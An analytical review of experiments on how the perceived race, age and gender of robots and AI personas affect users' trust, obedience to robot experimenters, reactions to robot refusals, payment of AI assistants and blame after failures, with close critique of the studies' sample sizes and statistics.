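Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who observes people with real robots in Europe and Asia, told Scientific American that race has not emerged as an important factor in this fieldwork. Obadia also doubts that results from American participants apply elsewhere. These objections are reasonable, because the research relies heavily on online experiments with Americans. But observers would probably not notice a delay of a few milliseconds, and few people would mention a bias they didn't know they had. Sparrow also favours experiments with real robots in ordinary settings, repeated with participants of different races. These experiments should include controls to check whether people are just reacting to dark and light surfaces.

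Even if robots can have a race, their colour may not determine which one. Sparrow notes that most humanoid robots have white surfaces, yet the word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and American stories about robot uprisings drew on fears of slave revolts. In the 1930s, Westinghouse toured the United States with "Rastus", a robot with black rubber skin and overalls, built as a racist caricature of a Black farm worker. A white robot that cleans floors could therefore seem White because of its surface or Black because of its role. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities by changing only the robot's colour, but they could give the same white robot a servant's job and a doctor's, then ask people to describe it.

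## Perceived age of a voice or face

Age is the least studied of the three demographic cues. Macieira and colleagues note in *Bits and Biases* that only a few researchers have examined how stereotypes affect trust in an AI's answers, and that those who studied gender have called for work on other stereotypes, including age. Most experiments on age concern health advice, shopping or teaching, and many varied age and gender together.

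### Making a machine sound old

According to Goodman, some research suggests that listeners can judge a person's age almost as accurately from the voice as from a photograph. Older people tend to speak more slowly and at a lower pitch. Their voices also have more jitter and shimmer, which are small, rapid fluctuations in pitch and loudness that make a voice sound shaky or hoarse. Designers can imitate these traits in synthetic speech. They can also suggest older age with wrinkles and grey hair in a picture, or with dated vocabulary or mention of a long career in text.

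It is hard to make a synthetic voice sound old. Goodman took a male and a female commercial voice, slowed them by 15%, lowered their pitch by 12% and added a slight wobble. Listeners put the "older" man at 43 on average and the "older" woman at 39, compared with 34 and 32 for the younger versions. Goodman's team had rejected even slower speech because it sounded unnatural. *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* also piloted voices meant to sound 60 to 70 years old, but dropped them because listeners had trouble judging their age. Much of the evidence on "older" voices is therefore about voices that sound middle-aged.

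*I am old too!* (Rızvanoğlu and Yücel, 2022) made stronger changes, using two male voices, one based on a man of 60 and the other on a man of 20. All 60 people who checked the voices agreed on their age ranges. But the younger voice spoke almost 40% faster, so listeners who preferred it may have been responding to its speed. Similarly, a voice lowered in pitch to sound older may seem more competent for reasons unrelated to age.

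### Experience and decline

An older persona can bring to mind the stereotype that older people are experienced, wise and calm, or the opposing one that their bodies and minds are in decline. *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance* (Pak, 2015) cites a study in which people described men and women aged 35 or 65. The negative stereotypes they mentioned were much more likely to concern age than gender.

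Someone's job can affect which stereotype people apply. Older doctors suffer less from negative stereotypes than older workers in general, but the details differ between studies of patients. In one that Goodman describes, people who judged doctors from photographs thought the older ones more competent and the younger ones more attentive to patients. In another, which Pak describes, people rated younger female doctors above older doctors of either gender for both manner and technical skill. Role congruity theory therefore gives no clear prediction for an AI health adviser, and people may also associate technology with youth, which would complicate the prediction further.

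### A diabetes adviser with four faces

*Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012) tested a decision aid for diabetes. Younger adults trusted the aid more when it had a young female agent, but older adults did not. This could be because the agent did not resemble them, or because older people think less of young female doctors.

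Pak, Anne McLaughlin and Brock Bass followed this up in 2014 with a study of 60 students, aged about 19 on average, and 47 adults aged about 73. Participants imagined they had just been diagnosed with diabetes, then rated their trust in 24 pieces of advice from smartphone apps on a seven-point scale. Each app showed a picture of a younger or older man or woman. A note gave the app's past accuracy as 45%, 70% or 95%, though the advice in the experiment was always correct.

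The table shows average trust calculated from the coefficients of a statistical model. In this model, the researchers assumed that trust changes by the same amount from each reliability level to the next.

| Agent | 45% reliable | 70% reliable | 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger woman | 3.52 | 4.61 | 5.70 |
| Younger man | 4.19 | 4.85 | 5.51 |
| Older woman | 3.90 | 4.63 | 5.36 |
| Older man | 4.15 | 4.92 | 5.69 |

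The app's reliability mattered most. Raising it from 45% to 95% added between 1.3 and 2.2 points, while the largest gap between any two agents at the same reliability was 0.67 points. This gap separated the younger man and the younger woman when the app was usually wrong, and it disappeared when the app was more reliable. The older man and the older woman differed significantly only at 70% reliability.

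The researchers concluded that people judge older women more harshly than younger ones, because the bias against older women appeared at a higher level of reliability. This is doubtful because, in the fitted model, the older man scores higher than the older woman by about the same amount at every reliability level (0.25, 0.29 and 0.33 points). The model could not show a gap that existed only at 70% reliability, but a gap of similar size at every level can easily reach statistical significance at one level and narrowly miss it at the others.

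The researchers had also predicted that stereotypes would matter only when an app's reliability was ambiguous, not when it was clearly good or bad. After seeing the results, they counted 45% reliability as ambiguous, although they also called it "catastrophically low".

Younger adults trusted older agents more than younger ones, but only when the agents were 45% reliable, and the agent's age explained only about 1% of the variation in those trust ratings. Older adults had no significant preference at any reliability level. Similarity attraction predicts that both groups would prefer agents of their own age. The researchers also found no significant evidence that older people specifically distrusted young female agents.

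They suggest using older agents to maintain young users' trust in imperfect automation. But if an older face makes users more trusting of an app that is wrong more than half the time, they may rely on it too much.

### Conflicting results for voices

Watkins (2021) ran a similar diabetes task with voices instead of pictures and found a different preference. Goodman found another in an experiment where voice assistants advised people on whether to seek medical care.

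| Study | Cue | Participants | Who did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues, 2014 | Picture | 107 younger and older adults | Male agents and older agents, on average |
| Watkins | Voice | Users of a simulated diabetes assistant | Younger female voice |
| Goodman | Voice | 150 younger and older adults | Younger male voice, by a small margin |
| *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness* | Voice | 335 online participants | Middle-aged male and younger female voices |

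In Goodman's experiment, people who used voice assistants more often did not trust the tested voices more. This gives little support to the idea that familiarity with commercial assistants explains why Watkins found more trust in the younger female voice. The differences in trust between Goodman's voices were very small. The younger male voice scored 3.29, compared with 3.18 for the older male voice and 3.19 for the younger female one. These gaps are about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the choice of voice explained only 2% of the variation in trust.

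The shopping experiment in the last row of the table found larger differences. Participants imagined using a voice assistant to look up household products, and each heard reviews in one type of voice. After each review, they rated how likely they were to buy the product. At the end, they rated how "compelling" and "convincing" the voice was.

The middle-aged female voice persuaded least. It scored about 0.4 standard deviations below both the middle-aged male voice and the younger female voice, which did best, and these were the only two significant differences. This looks like a penalty for ageing that applies to women but not to men.

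The combination of age and gender had no significant direct effect on purchase ratings. The researchers inferred an indirect effect, in which the combination changed how persuasive the voice seemed, which then affected the decision. But participants rated the voice after making their decisions, so the decisions may have influenced how they rated it. In real sales calls, Jia and colleagues found no overall effect of a voice's perceived age.

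### Why age and gender together need large samples

To find out whether ageing harms female voices more than male ones, researchers must compare the gap between older male and female voices with the gap between younger ones. The difference between these gaps is called an interaction. If each participant hears one voice, the smallest interaction detectable with 80% power is about 2.8 × √(4/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of people in each of the four groups. The shopping experiment had about 84 people per group, so it could reliably detect an interaction only if the gaps differed by at least about 0.61 standard deviations. The researchers chose their sample size using a calculation for comparing four groups, not for detecting an interaction.

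Suppose that men's voices have an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations among older voices and none among younger ones. An experiment would need 784 people per group, or 3,136 in total, to detect this difference reliably. It would need about 12,500 people to test whether the pattern also differs between younger and older users.

Pak and Goodman needed fewer people for some comparisons because each participant rated every version, but their comparisons between younger and older users relied on only 107 and 150 people. Pak and colleagues used only one picture for each kind of agent, so participants may have disliked a particular older woman's face rather than older women in general.

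### Whether users want an agent of their own age

According to Lau and colleagues' summary of Edwards and colleagues (2019), students "high in age identification" found an AI instructor with an older-sounding voice more credible and motivating, and felt more strongly that it was socially present. Similarity attraction and social identity theory both predict the opposite if these students identified with their own age group, since most students are young. Lau and colleagues suggest that the stereotype of professors as older outweighed similarity.

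"Age identification" could also mean that the students identified with the age group the voice suggested. The result would then fit social identity theory, since students who felt they belonged with the instructor rated it more highly. But it would still count against a simple similarity account, because a 20-year-old student can identify with an instructor who sounds much older.

Sören Traulsen found no such pattern in an experiment with AI-animated teachers in educational videos. Each of the 218 participants watched a younger or older, male or female teacher. The teacher's age and gender did not affect how much participants identified with it, how interested they were or how much they learned, and they did no better with a teacher like themselves. If half the participants saw an older teacher, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations or more, so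 it may have missed a small effect.

Goodman's participants likewise trusted a voice no more when it matched their age and gender, but they trusted it more when they felt it was similar to them. That feeling may increase trust, or people may feel more similar to a voice they already trust. The test of matching was weak for older participants, who were 70 on average, because the oldest-sounding voice seemed to be in its forties. They also reported feeling about 16% younger than they were, or about 59 for a 70-year-old, so a designer who wants to match an older user's age would have to choose between actual and felt age.

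An older voice can put off even older people. Rızvanoğlu and Yücel had 60 Turkish adults aged 65 to 75 talk to a smart speaker about the Covid-19 quarantine, while a researcher secretly chose its replies. Most did not identify with the older voice. Fifty believed they could learn new things from younger people, and many associated technology with youth. One man said that the slow speech made him feel old, and wondered if the assistant thought he was too old to understand. He may have objected less to the voice's age than to being talked down to. The evidence comes from interviews, and each person heard only one voice, but it suggests that people may not apply the experience stereotype to machines as they do to other people.

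A job title may suggest expertise more reliably. In *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults*, older people had more trust in the ability and integrity of a health assistant called Doctor Li than in one without a medical background, although both gave the same information. People can also prefer one agent but consider another more expert. *The Impact of Pedagogical Agents' Gender on Academic Learning* describes two experiments in which elderly people preferred pictures of female health agents but rated male ones as more expert and authoritarian.

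### Childlike agents

Adults seldom take orders from children and usually hold them less responsible for mistakes. A childlike robot might therefore have less authority and be blamed less, but none of these experiments tested either idea. Goodman excluded three synthetic voices because Amazon labelled them as children's. The closest evidence comes from Peng, Mattila and Sharma, who tested a "cute" restaurant robot. It may have looked young, but they didn't compare it with a plainer robot.

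Researchers would need to measure authority and responsibility separately, because a childlike form could affect one without the other. For example, hotel guests might ignore a childlike robot that tells them to leave a corridor, yet blame it as much as any other robot for losing their luggage. Researchers could test the same robot with several children's and adults' voices, have it give an instruction and later make a mistake, and record how many people comply and how much they blame it.

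## Obeying a machine's orders and accepting its refusals

People who obey an order may still disagree with it. To measure obedience, researchers have someone in authority tell participants to do something tedious or unpleasant, and record how far they go before they refuse. Most obedience experiments with machines compare a robot with a human, and very few compare robots that differ in perceived gender, race or age.

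### Renaming files for a robot

At the University of Manitoba in Canada, researchers asked people to change file extensions by hand from ".jpg" to ".png". James Young and Derek Cormier, who worked on the experiment, describe it in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants believed they were producing examples for a machine learning system. The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000, and participants did not know how many batches there would be. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked.

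The experimenter was a 27-year-old male actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall robot with a childlike voice, for the other half. When a participant tried to stop, the experimenter replied with up to four increasingly firm prompts, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant still insisted on stopping after the last prompt. With the human experimenter, 86% of participants continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot.

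Participants argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had suspected it was broken, but they had carried on anyway.

It is less clear whom they were obeying. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a hidden operator controlled the robot, and participants were told they were helping the engineering department test it. The researchers noted that participants might have attributed the robot's authority to a person. Someone who keeps renaming files for a robot in a university laboratory may be obeying the scientists who put it there. Chang, Rea and colleagues make a similar point in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, noting that robots in this whole line of research had authority because a human researcher had introduced them as experimenters or coaches.

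The 40-point gap is also hard to interpret because the robot was tiny and sounded like a child, so participants may have refused it partly because of its apparent age. Follow-up experiments in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) give some evidence against this. Obedience was 38% with a disc-shaped robot and 50% with one that resembled a computer server, neither of which had a child's body. The experiments found no significant effect of the robot's form, but one of them had only 32 participants. Even if they had been split into just two equal groups, the experiment could have reliably detected only a difference of about 50 percentage points.

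Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) at SWPS University in Poland later repeated the task with Pepper, a robot about twice as tall as Nao. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, they found that 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. An experiment would need about 230 people per group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

Participants also got less done for the robot, changing an average of 224 files, compared with 355 for the human, according to SWPS University. They averaged 82 seconds per file with the robot and 23 seconds with the human. If everyone with the robot had worked that slowly for the same total time, they would have changed about 72% fewer files, rather than 37% fewer, so a few extremely slow participants probably raised the average time. Still, the result illustrates that people can obey a supervisor to the end while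 making little effort.

### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

These experiments took their prompts from Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience at Yale in the 1960s. Milgram's participants believed they were testing another volunteer's memory and giving an electric shock for each mistake, with the voltage rising each time. The other volunteer was an actor who received no shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest voltage, according to the British Psychological Society.

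Researchers now use a milder version of Milgram's procedure called "obedience lite". Its shock generator has ten buttons and stops at 150 volts, whereas Milgram's went up to 450. The procedure therefore tests whether people will start hurting someone on command, but not whether they will continue to levels that seem dangerous.

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a professor gave the orders to 20 people and a robot gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who refused the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at button 8.

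With such small groups, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, by Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, describes an earlier Polish replication with a human experimenter that also found 90% obedience. If nearly everyone completes this procedure whoever is in charge, a robot could get the same result as a professor even if it had less authority. Renaming files for 80 minutes gives people many more occasions to quit, which may be why robots did worse on that task.

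| Order | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Rename files for 80 minutes (Canada) | 86% | 46% (Nao), 38% (disc), 50% (server) |
| Rename files (Poland) | 75% | 63% (Pepper) |
| Press ten shock buttons (Poland) | 90% | 90% |

People may give every shock in an obedience experiment without accepting the experimenter's authority. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. Milgram's participants had to follow five steps for each shock, such as reading a question aloud and announcing the voltage. Those who continued to the maximum, whom Milgram counted as obedient, skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48% of their shock sequences, compared with 31% for those who eventually refused. Most often, they read questions over the actor's screams. They may have been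 anxious or trying to get the session over with, and people may follow a robot's orders for the same reasons.

### A female professor and a male professor

The most direct test of whether an authority's gender affects obedience used human experimenters. In *Authority Knows No Gender*, Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero (2025) ran the ten-button procedure with 80 people, half of whom took orders from a female professor and half from a male one. Full obedience was 88% with the woman and 90% with the man, a difference of one person in groups of 40. Petrova (2026) reports in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* that the professor's gender also made no difference to how many prompts participants needed or when the few who refused stopped.

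Near-total obedience can hide a difference in authority. Suppose people vary in how much pressure they need to continue, and a female professor exerts 0.3 standard deviations less pressure than a male one. If half of people would complete a task for the man, 38% would complete it for the woman, a gap of 12 points. If 90% would complete it for him, 84% would complete it for her, a gap of 6 points. Detecting the smaller gap reliably would take about 450 people per professor. The experiment had 40, and its results are compatible with a true obedience rate up to about 16 points lower for the woman.

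The researchers also suspected that they might have missed an effect because so few participants refused. They therefore asked 793 Polish internet users to imagine the same situation and say when they would stop. Again, the professor's gender made no significant difference. This sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, but people are poor at predicting how they would behave with a professor present.

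Participants with more sexist attitudes said they would give more shocks, whether the professor was a man or a woman. The researchers suggest that such people respect hierarchy in general, and that a professor's rank outweighs gender. If so, gender may matter less when a machine has a recognised role, such as a hospital robot that enforces visiting hours, than when its right to give orders is unclear. The experiment is a weak test of role congruity theory, though, because Poles may not think of psychology professors as particularly male. The researchers recommend testing other authority figures, such as military officers.

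The file-renaming task would be better suited to comparing a male-voiced robot with a female-voiced one, because about 50% of people obey a robot in it, so a voice could raise or lower that rate. To reliably detect a drop from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 385 people per voice. If everyone stayed for 80 minutes, the sessions would take more than 1,000 hours, which may help explain why such experiments are rare. An experiment on perceived race or age would need as many people for each pair of personas.

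### Guard robots and the user's gender

Chang and colleagues mention an experiment outside the laboratory in which a robot stood in front of a building's exit and told people to use another one. The other exit was only 30 metres away, so obeying took little effort. When the robot only spoke and held up a sign, 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. When it spoke without a sign, but rose in height and opened its arms to block the way, 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed, and people rated it as more aggressive. Chance could explain the difference in obedience, but there is no evidence that the more forceful behaviour helped. The robot used a low, dominating voice in both versions, so the experiment does not show whether people would have obeyed a higher or more feminine voice less often.

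The "gender effects" reported in this field often concern the user's gender. In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed 200 people a video of a male-voiced guard robot that checked visitors' badges. It admitted two men but turned away a third, who seemed confused and kept approaching. The robot warned him, then shone a dazzling strobe light at him. The video left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

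Women trusted the robot more than men did, scoring it 3.89 on average compared with 3.39, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They also rated it as more capable and more benevolent. Gallimore and colleagues suggest that women may have responded well to a robot of the opposite gender, which would fit the museum experiment by Siegel, Breazeal and Norton. But they did not test a female-voiced robot, so women might trust any guard robot more than men do. Male viewers may also have found it easier to imagine themselves as the target, because all three visitors in the video were men. None of the viewers had to obey the robot themselves.

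Evidence on the effect of the robot's own gender is limited. Tay and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on trust. *Gender and Security Robot Interactions* (Ye, Bhatti and Robert, 2024) reviewed the literature on users' and robots' gender and found mixed support for the claim that gender matters.

### Pepper as the boss

Giving a robot authority can make people less willing to listen to it. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021), participants worked on difficult memory and attention tasks. Each participant gave an answer, heard a suggestion from the robot Pepper and then gave a final answer. The study measured deference rather than obedience, based on how far the final answer moved towards the suggestion.

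The 32 participants were in two groups. For one group, Pepper was the experimenter. It called participants into a room with no human present, and many looked uncomfortable at first. For the other group, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women when it was a helper. When it was the experimenter, it was about 45% persuasive with women and 25% with men.

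Saunderson suggests that people did not regard a robot as a legitimate authority, and that men may have felt more threatened by one. Both explanations are plausible, but a human researcher had also vouched for the robot when it was the helper. Participants who met Pepper alone may have wondered whether it was working properly. To separate these explanations, a human could introduce the robot in both conditions and say either that it was in charge or that it was there to help.

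The difference between men and women is much less certain than the overall result. Each condition had 16 people, or about eight men and eight women if the genders were evenly split. An experiment of that size can reliably detect a difference in how authority affects men and women only if the difference is about two standard deviations or more. Saunderson also said that earlier studies of robot persuasion had generally found little difference between men and women, which is another reason to want a replication.

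Participants were more willing to take Pepper's advice when it offered money for correct answers than when it threatened to deduct money for wrong ones. But the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes the rewards as coming before the penalties. If that was the order for everyone, participants may have relied less on Pepper during the penalties because they had already practised the tasks.

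Pepper's apparent gender may matter too. *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) describes the robot's body as implicitly feminine because it has a narrow waist and a skirt-like lower half. If participants saw Pepper as female, the men may have been resisting a female boss rather than a robot boss, as role congruity theory would predict. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it used only one robot. The same uncertainty applies to the Polish file-renaming experiment, where participants may also have seen Pepper as female.

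The Toronto result is consistent with the finding that people press shock buttons for a robot, because a robot's authority can increase compliance with its orders without increasing deference to its advice. Participants may follow an order because it states what the experiment requires and they agreed to take part. Advice about a puzzle is useful only if it is correct, and putting a robot in charge does not make it better at puzzles.

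People may also comply with a robot they do not see as an authority. Chang and colleagues showed 942 people online videos of a Pepper robot. In one version, it conversed more freely, varied its speed and response times, and seemed to sense people without looking at them. In their analysis, this behaviour made people more likely to comply with the robot's requests, although they rated its authority lower.

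### When the robot says no

AI assistants sometimes have to refuse requests, such as harmful or dishonest ones. Earlier research found that people like a robot less and judge it too harsh if it sternly refuses a minor request. Jackson and colleagues tested whether the robot's gender also matters.

In one study, 118 Americans, 54 women and 64 men, watched videos of a man and a woman playing the board game Battleship with a Nao robot. When one player left to take a phone call, the other asked the robot for a hint on how to win, or asked it to check whether a wallet on the table had any money in it. The robot refused either mildly ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to do that?") or sternly ("You shouldn't ask me to do that. It's wrong!").

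Every participant saw all four combinations of request and refusal. For half, the robot was called Bob and had a male synthetic voice and blue subtitles; for the rest, it was called Alice and had a female voice and pink subtitles. The researchers also varied whether the man or the woman made the requests. After each video, participants rated how likeable the robot was and whether its reply was too harsh or not harsh enough. They rated the reply's directness and politeness in the same way.

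Jackson and colleagues conclude that refusing may be more favourable for a male robot than for a female one. Their best evidence is that male participants tended to like the male robot more after a stern refusal and the female robot less (p = 0.002 for the interaction). This fits their prediction that people would penalise a female robot for being assertive. However, none of the individual comparisons behind this interaction was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

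Women instead tended to like a robot better when it refused someone of its own apparent gender (Alice refusing the woman, Bob refusing the man). Participants of both genders tended to judge a robot of their own gender less harsh (p = 0.007), but again no individual comparison was significant. The study therefore does not show that people in general accept refusals better from male robots.

The number of possible results is another reason for caution. The experiment had five factors: the genders of the participant, the robot and the player, the seriousness of the request, and the sternness of the refusal. A full analysis tests 31 main effects and interactions for each outcome, so one or two could be significant by chance. Splitting the participants by the three gender factors leaves only about 15 people per group. Jackson and colleagues predicted a disadvantage for female robots in advance,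 which makes that pattern more credible. But they also predicted that people would dislike refusals of male players more. They found roughly the opposite, and participants thought the robot was too polite when it refused the man.

The seriousness of the request and the sternness of the refusal had much larger effects than whether the robot's and participant's genders matched. Seriousness explained about 40% of the variation in harshness ratings that the other factors left unexplained, sternness about 20%, and gender match 6%. Participants found the stern reply too harsh for the hint and the mild one not harsh enough for the wallet. A developer who wants users to accept refusals should therefore first match the firmness of the wording to the request.

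The robot's gender could still matter in practice. If users resent firm refusals from a female-voiced assistant, a company that tests for user satisfaction might gradually make its female persona more apologetic than its male one. Users might then take the female persona's refusals less seriously and keep asking. How a robot words its response may also matter, since earlier research cited by Jackson and colleagues found that a robot can make people apply moral norms less strongly just by asking a question about an immoral command.

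The participants in this experiment only watched someone else being refused. People whose own request is refused may be angrier, or may care more about getting what they asked for than about the speaker's manner. Researchers could test this by having a voice assistant decline a real request in the same words, in either a male or a female voice, and counting how many users accept the first refusal. If about half accept it from one voice, detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,560 users per voice. That is a lot for a laboratory, but a company with a widely used assistant could easily run the test.

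## Credit, blame and mistreatment

After a task, people decide who deserves credit for a success or blame for a failure, and they may take out their annoyance on whoever they were dealing with. An AI persona gives them a face or voice to direct these reactions at, and its perceived gender or race may affect how they react.

### Less pay for Johanna

In 2026, researchers from the University of Limerick, SKEMA Business School and the University of Zurich reported that people paid an AI assistant less when it looked like a woman (International Business Times UK, *AI Gender Pay Gap Exposed as Female-Looking Agent Is Paid 10.25% Less*, 2026). The 189 participants did tasks in a virtual reality office with a text chatbot, a desk robot and a human-like assistant called either Johan or Johanna, all running on the same language model. Participants then received money to divide between themselves and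 the assistants (Bhutia, *AI Gender Bias*, 2026).

Loupia (2026), in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins*, reports that Johan worked with 93 people and Johanna with 96, and that Johanna received 42 centimes less on average from a pot of 4 Swiss francs. This doesn't fit most headlines, which report that Johanna earned 10.25% less than Johan. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of Johan's pay, Johan would have received about 4.10 francs, more than the whole pot. The percentage makes more sense as a share of the pot, since 10.25% of 4 francs is 41 centimes. In that case, the gap in pay was larger than 10.25%. For example, if Johan received half the pot, Johanna received 21% less.

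Both men and women paid Johanna less, which counts against similarity attraction. Yet participants trusted the two assistants about equally and gave them similar credit for the work, according to the paper's results as quoted in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026). Participants also said they did not care about an assistant's gender. The lower pay may reveal a bias that did not show in the ratings, because participants paid Johanna out of their own share but could give fair-minded answers on a questionnaire without losing money.

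The experiment may instead have been too small to detect a difference in credit. With 93 and 96 people in the two groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.41 standard deviations or more, so people may have given Johanna slightly less credit as well as less money.

Gender itself may also not have caused the gap. Participants saw Johanna as less human-like than Johan, and they paid both of them more than the desk robot. If people pay more to assistants that seem more human, Johanna may have been paid less because the avatar seemed less human. Perugia and Lisy describe a similar result in Jung's experiment with hats and earmuffs, in which students found the male version of the robot more human-like and more animate than the female one. This suggests that the difference in human-likeness isn't just the result of one badly drawn avatar, although pink earmuffs could make any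 robot look like a toy. Researchers could separate the two explanations by creating several versions of Johan and Johanna and using only those that independent judges find equally human-like.

### A rejection from four different faces

Blame is easier to study when everyone gets the same bad news, as in the simulated job interviews by Lau and colleagues. In July 2025, they recruited 228 people in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and analysed the results of 215. Participants imagined applying for a customer support job at a technology company. A photorealistic avatar asked them four questions, reacted to their answers and sometimes asked for more detail. Most interviews lasted about three minutes.

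Participants then rated their trust in the interviewer and clicked a button to see the hiring decision. In a recorded video, the same avatar politely turned them down. After the rejection, they rated how fair the outcome was and whether their ethnicity had influenced how the interviewer treated them. About 95% correctly identified the avatar's gender, and about as many correctly identified its race.

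Participants suspected ethnic bias more when the avatar was of a different race. Their ratings averaged 2.19 out of 5, compared with 1.82 when the avatar was of their own race (p = 0.027), a gap of about 0.31 standard deviations. Lau and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.023, which means that racial match explained about 2% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Both averages were below the midpoint of 3, so both groups tended to reject the idea that ethnicity had mattered.

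The results for fairness were more surprising. These are the average ratings of how fair the outcome was, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Avatar of the same gender | Avatar of a different gender |
|---|---|---|
| **Avatar of the same race** | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| **Avatar of a different race** | 2.64 | 2.90 |

Neither race nor gender had a main effect, but their interaction was significant (p = 0.030, partial eta squared 0.022). Participants who shared exactly one trait with the avatar found the outcome less fair than those who shared both or neither. According to social identity theory, those who shared neither should have given the lowest ratings.

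Lau and colleagues suggest that a mixture of shared and unshared traits leads to more scrutiny. Perhaps when a white male interviewer rejects a white woman, she can easily single out gender as the difference between them. If the interviewer is a Black man, he differs from her in both race and gender, so neither stands out as much. But this doesn't explain why she would be as satisfied with him as with a white woman, and Lau and colleagues had not predicted the pattern.

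The estimate is also imprecise. Sharing one trait differed from the other two situations by 0.28 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.54). The researchers also asked whether the interview procedure was fair and whether participants suspected gender bias, but they report no tests of either in their results section. The fairness pattern could therefore be a chance result among several outcomes.

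The design does rule out the explanation that one avatar had a friendlier face. Each of the four avatars interviewed people who shared both of its traits, one of them or neither, so a friendlier face would have raised the ratings in all four cells of the table.

Trust averaged between 5.44 and 5.53 out of 7 in every group, whether or not the avatar matched the participant. Participants rated trust only before they were rejected, so the ratings can't show whether the rejection affected it. Technical University of Munich's *How fair does AI seem in job interviews?* describes participants' views as changing after the rejection, but the experiment cannot show this, because participants rated fairness and bias only afterwards. Everyone was rejected, so there were also no successful applicants to compare them with, and such applicants might have given the same answers. Some reactions to race began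 earlier, during the interview. Among the 152 participants with usable eye-tracking data, those with an avatar of a different race focused more on its face.

Participants also trusted the Black avatars' competence and reliability slightly more than the white avatars' (5.64 compared with 5.28 out of 7, p = 0.020), and they were more willing to have another AI interview. Davis's Black sales bot and Mahmood and Huang's dark-skinned avatars had similar small advantages. This study's result is weaker evidence than its results on matching, because it used only two Black faces and two white ones, and people may have liked those particular Black faces.

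The sample included only Black and white people who identified as men or women. Participants' pay did not depend on how well they did in the interview, and someone who has lost out on a real job may react much more strongly. HeyGen, which makes the avatars, gave the researchers free access to its software but had no role in the study.

### Why another interview study found no effect

Biswas and colleagues (2024) also varied the race and gender of a virtual interviewer and found no main effect of either. This result and Lau's can both be true. If Black applicants are suspicious of a white interviewer and white applicants are suspicious of a Black one, race has no main effect, and the pattern appears only when researchers compare the interviewer's race with the applicant's. According to Lau and colleagues, Biswas's study did not make that comparison.

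It did find that applicants' own demographics affected how fair they thought the interview was, apparently because the interviewer felt more like a real presence to some groups than to others. A company that tests its avatar on only one group of applicants could therefore get a misleading result even if the avatar's race and gender make no difference.

Lau's interview was also more interactive. The interviewer could nod, respond to pauses and ask follow-up questions, whereas Biswas's asked recorded questions. Biswas's study did not examine how applicants reacted to a decision. People may pay more attention to who an interviewer seems to be when it converses naturally and then turns them down. Researchers could test this by using the same avatars in recorded and live interviews, and by hiring half of the applicants.

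### Blame when nobody knows who made the mistake

The applicants in Lau's study knew who had rejected them, but when people work with an AI, it can be unclear who caused a failure. This leaves more room for appearance to influence their judgment. Matsui and Koike (2021), in *Who Is to Blame?*, created this situation with a guessing game that each of the 319 participants played with a virtual partner. Both were supposed to identify a sound, such as a key or a coin dropping, and the game would end if either got it wrong. After the third round, the partner always announced, "Oh, you or I made a mistake."

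The partner looked like a human, a robot, a dog or an angel, or had no visible form, but it always had the same synthetic voice. Participants rated their own responsibility and the partner's separately, from 0 to 100. They blamed themselves less when their partner looked like a robot than when it looked like an angel. They also trusted the robot least after the failure, although trust had not differed significantly between partners before the game.

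The partner's appearance affected how much participants blamed themselves but had no significant effect on how much they blamed the partner, so the ratings do not show that the robot's appearance moved blame from the user to the machine. The groups may also have differed from the start, because people seem to have signed up for a separate online task for each partner instead of being randomly assigned to one.

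Matsui and Koike suggest that people blame themselves more when their partner seems able to feel. Across the five partners, perceived ability to feel correlated at 0.55 with the share of participants who thought the mistake was their own. This is not significant, since with only five data points a correlation would have to reach about 0.88. The idea is still worth testing for gender, because people tend to see female robots as more caring. If they also see them as more able to feel, they may be more reluctant to blame a female persona.

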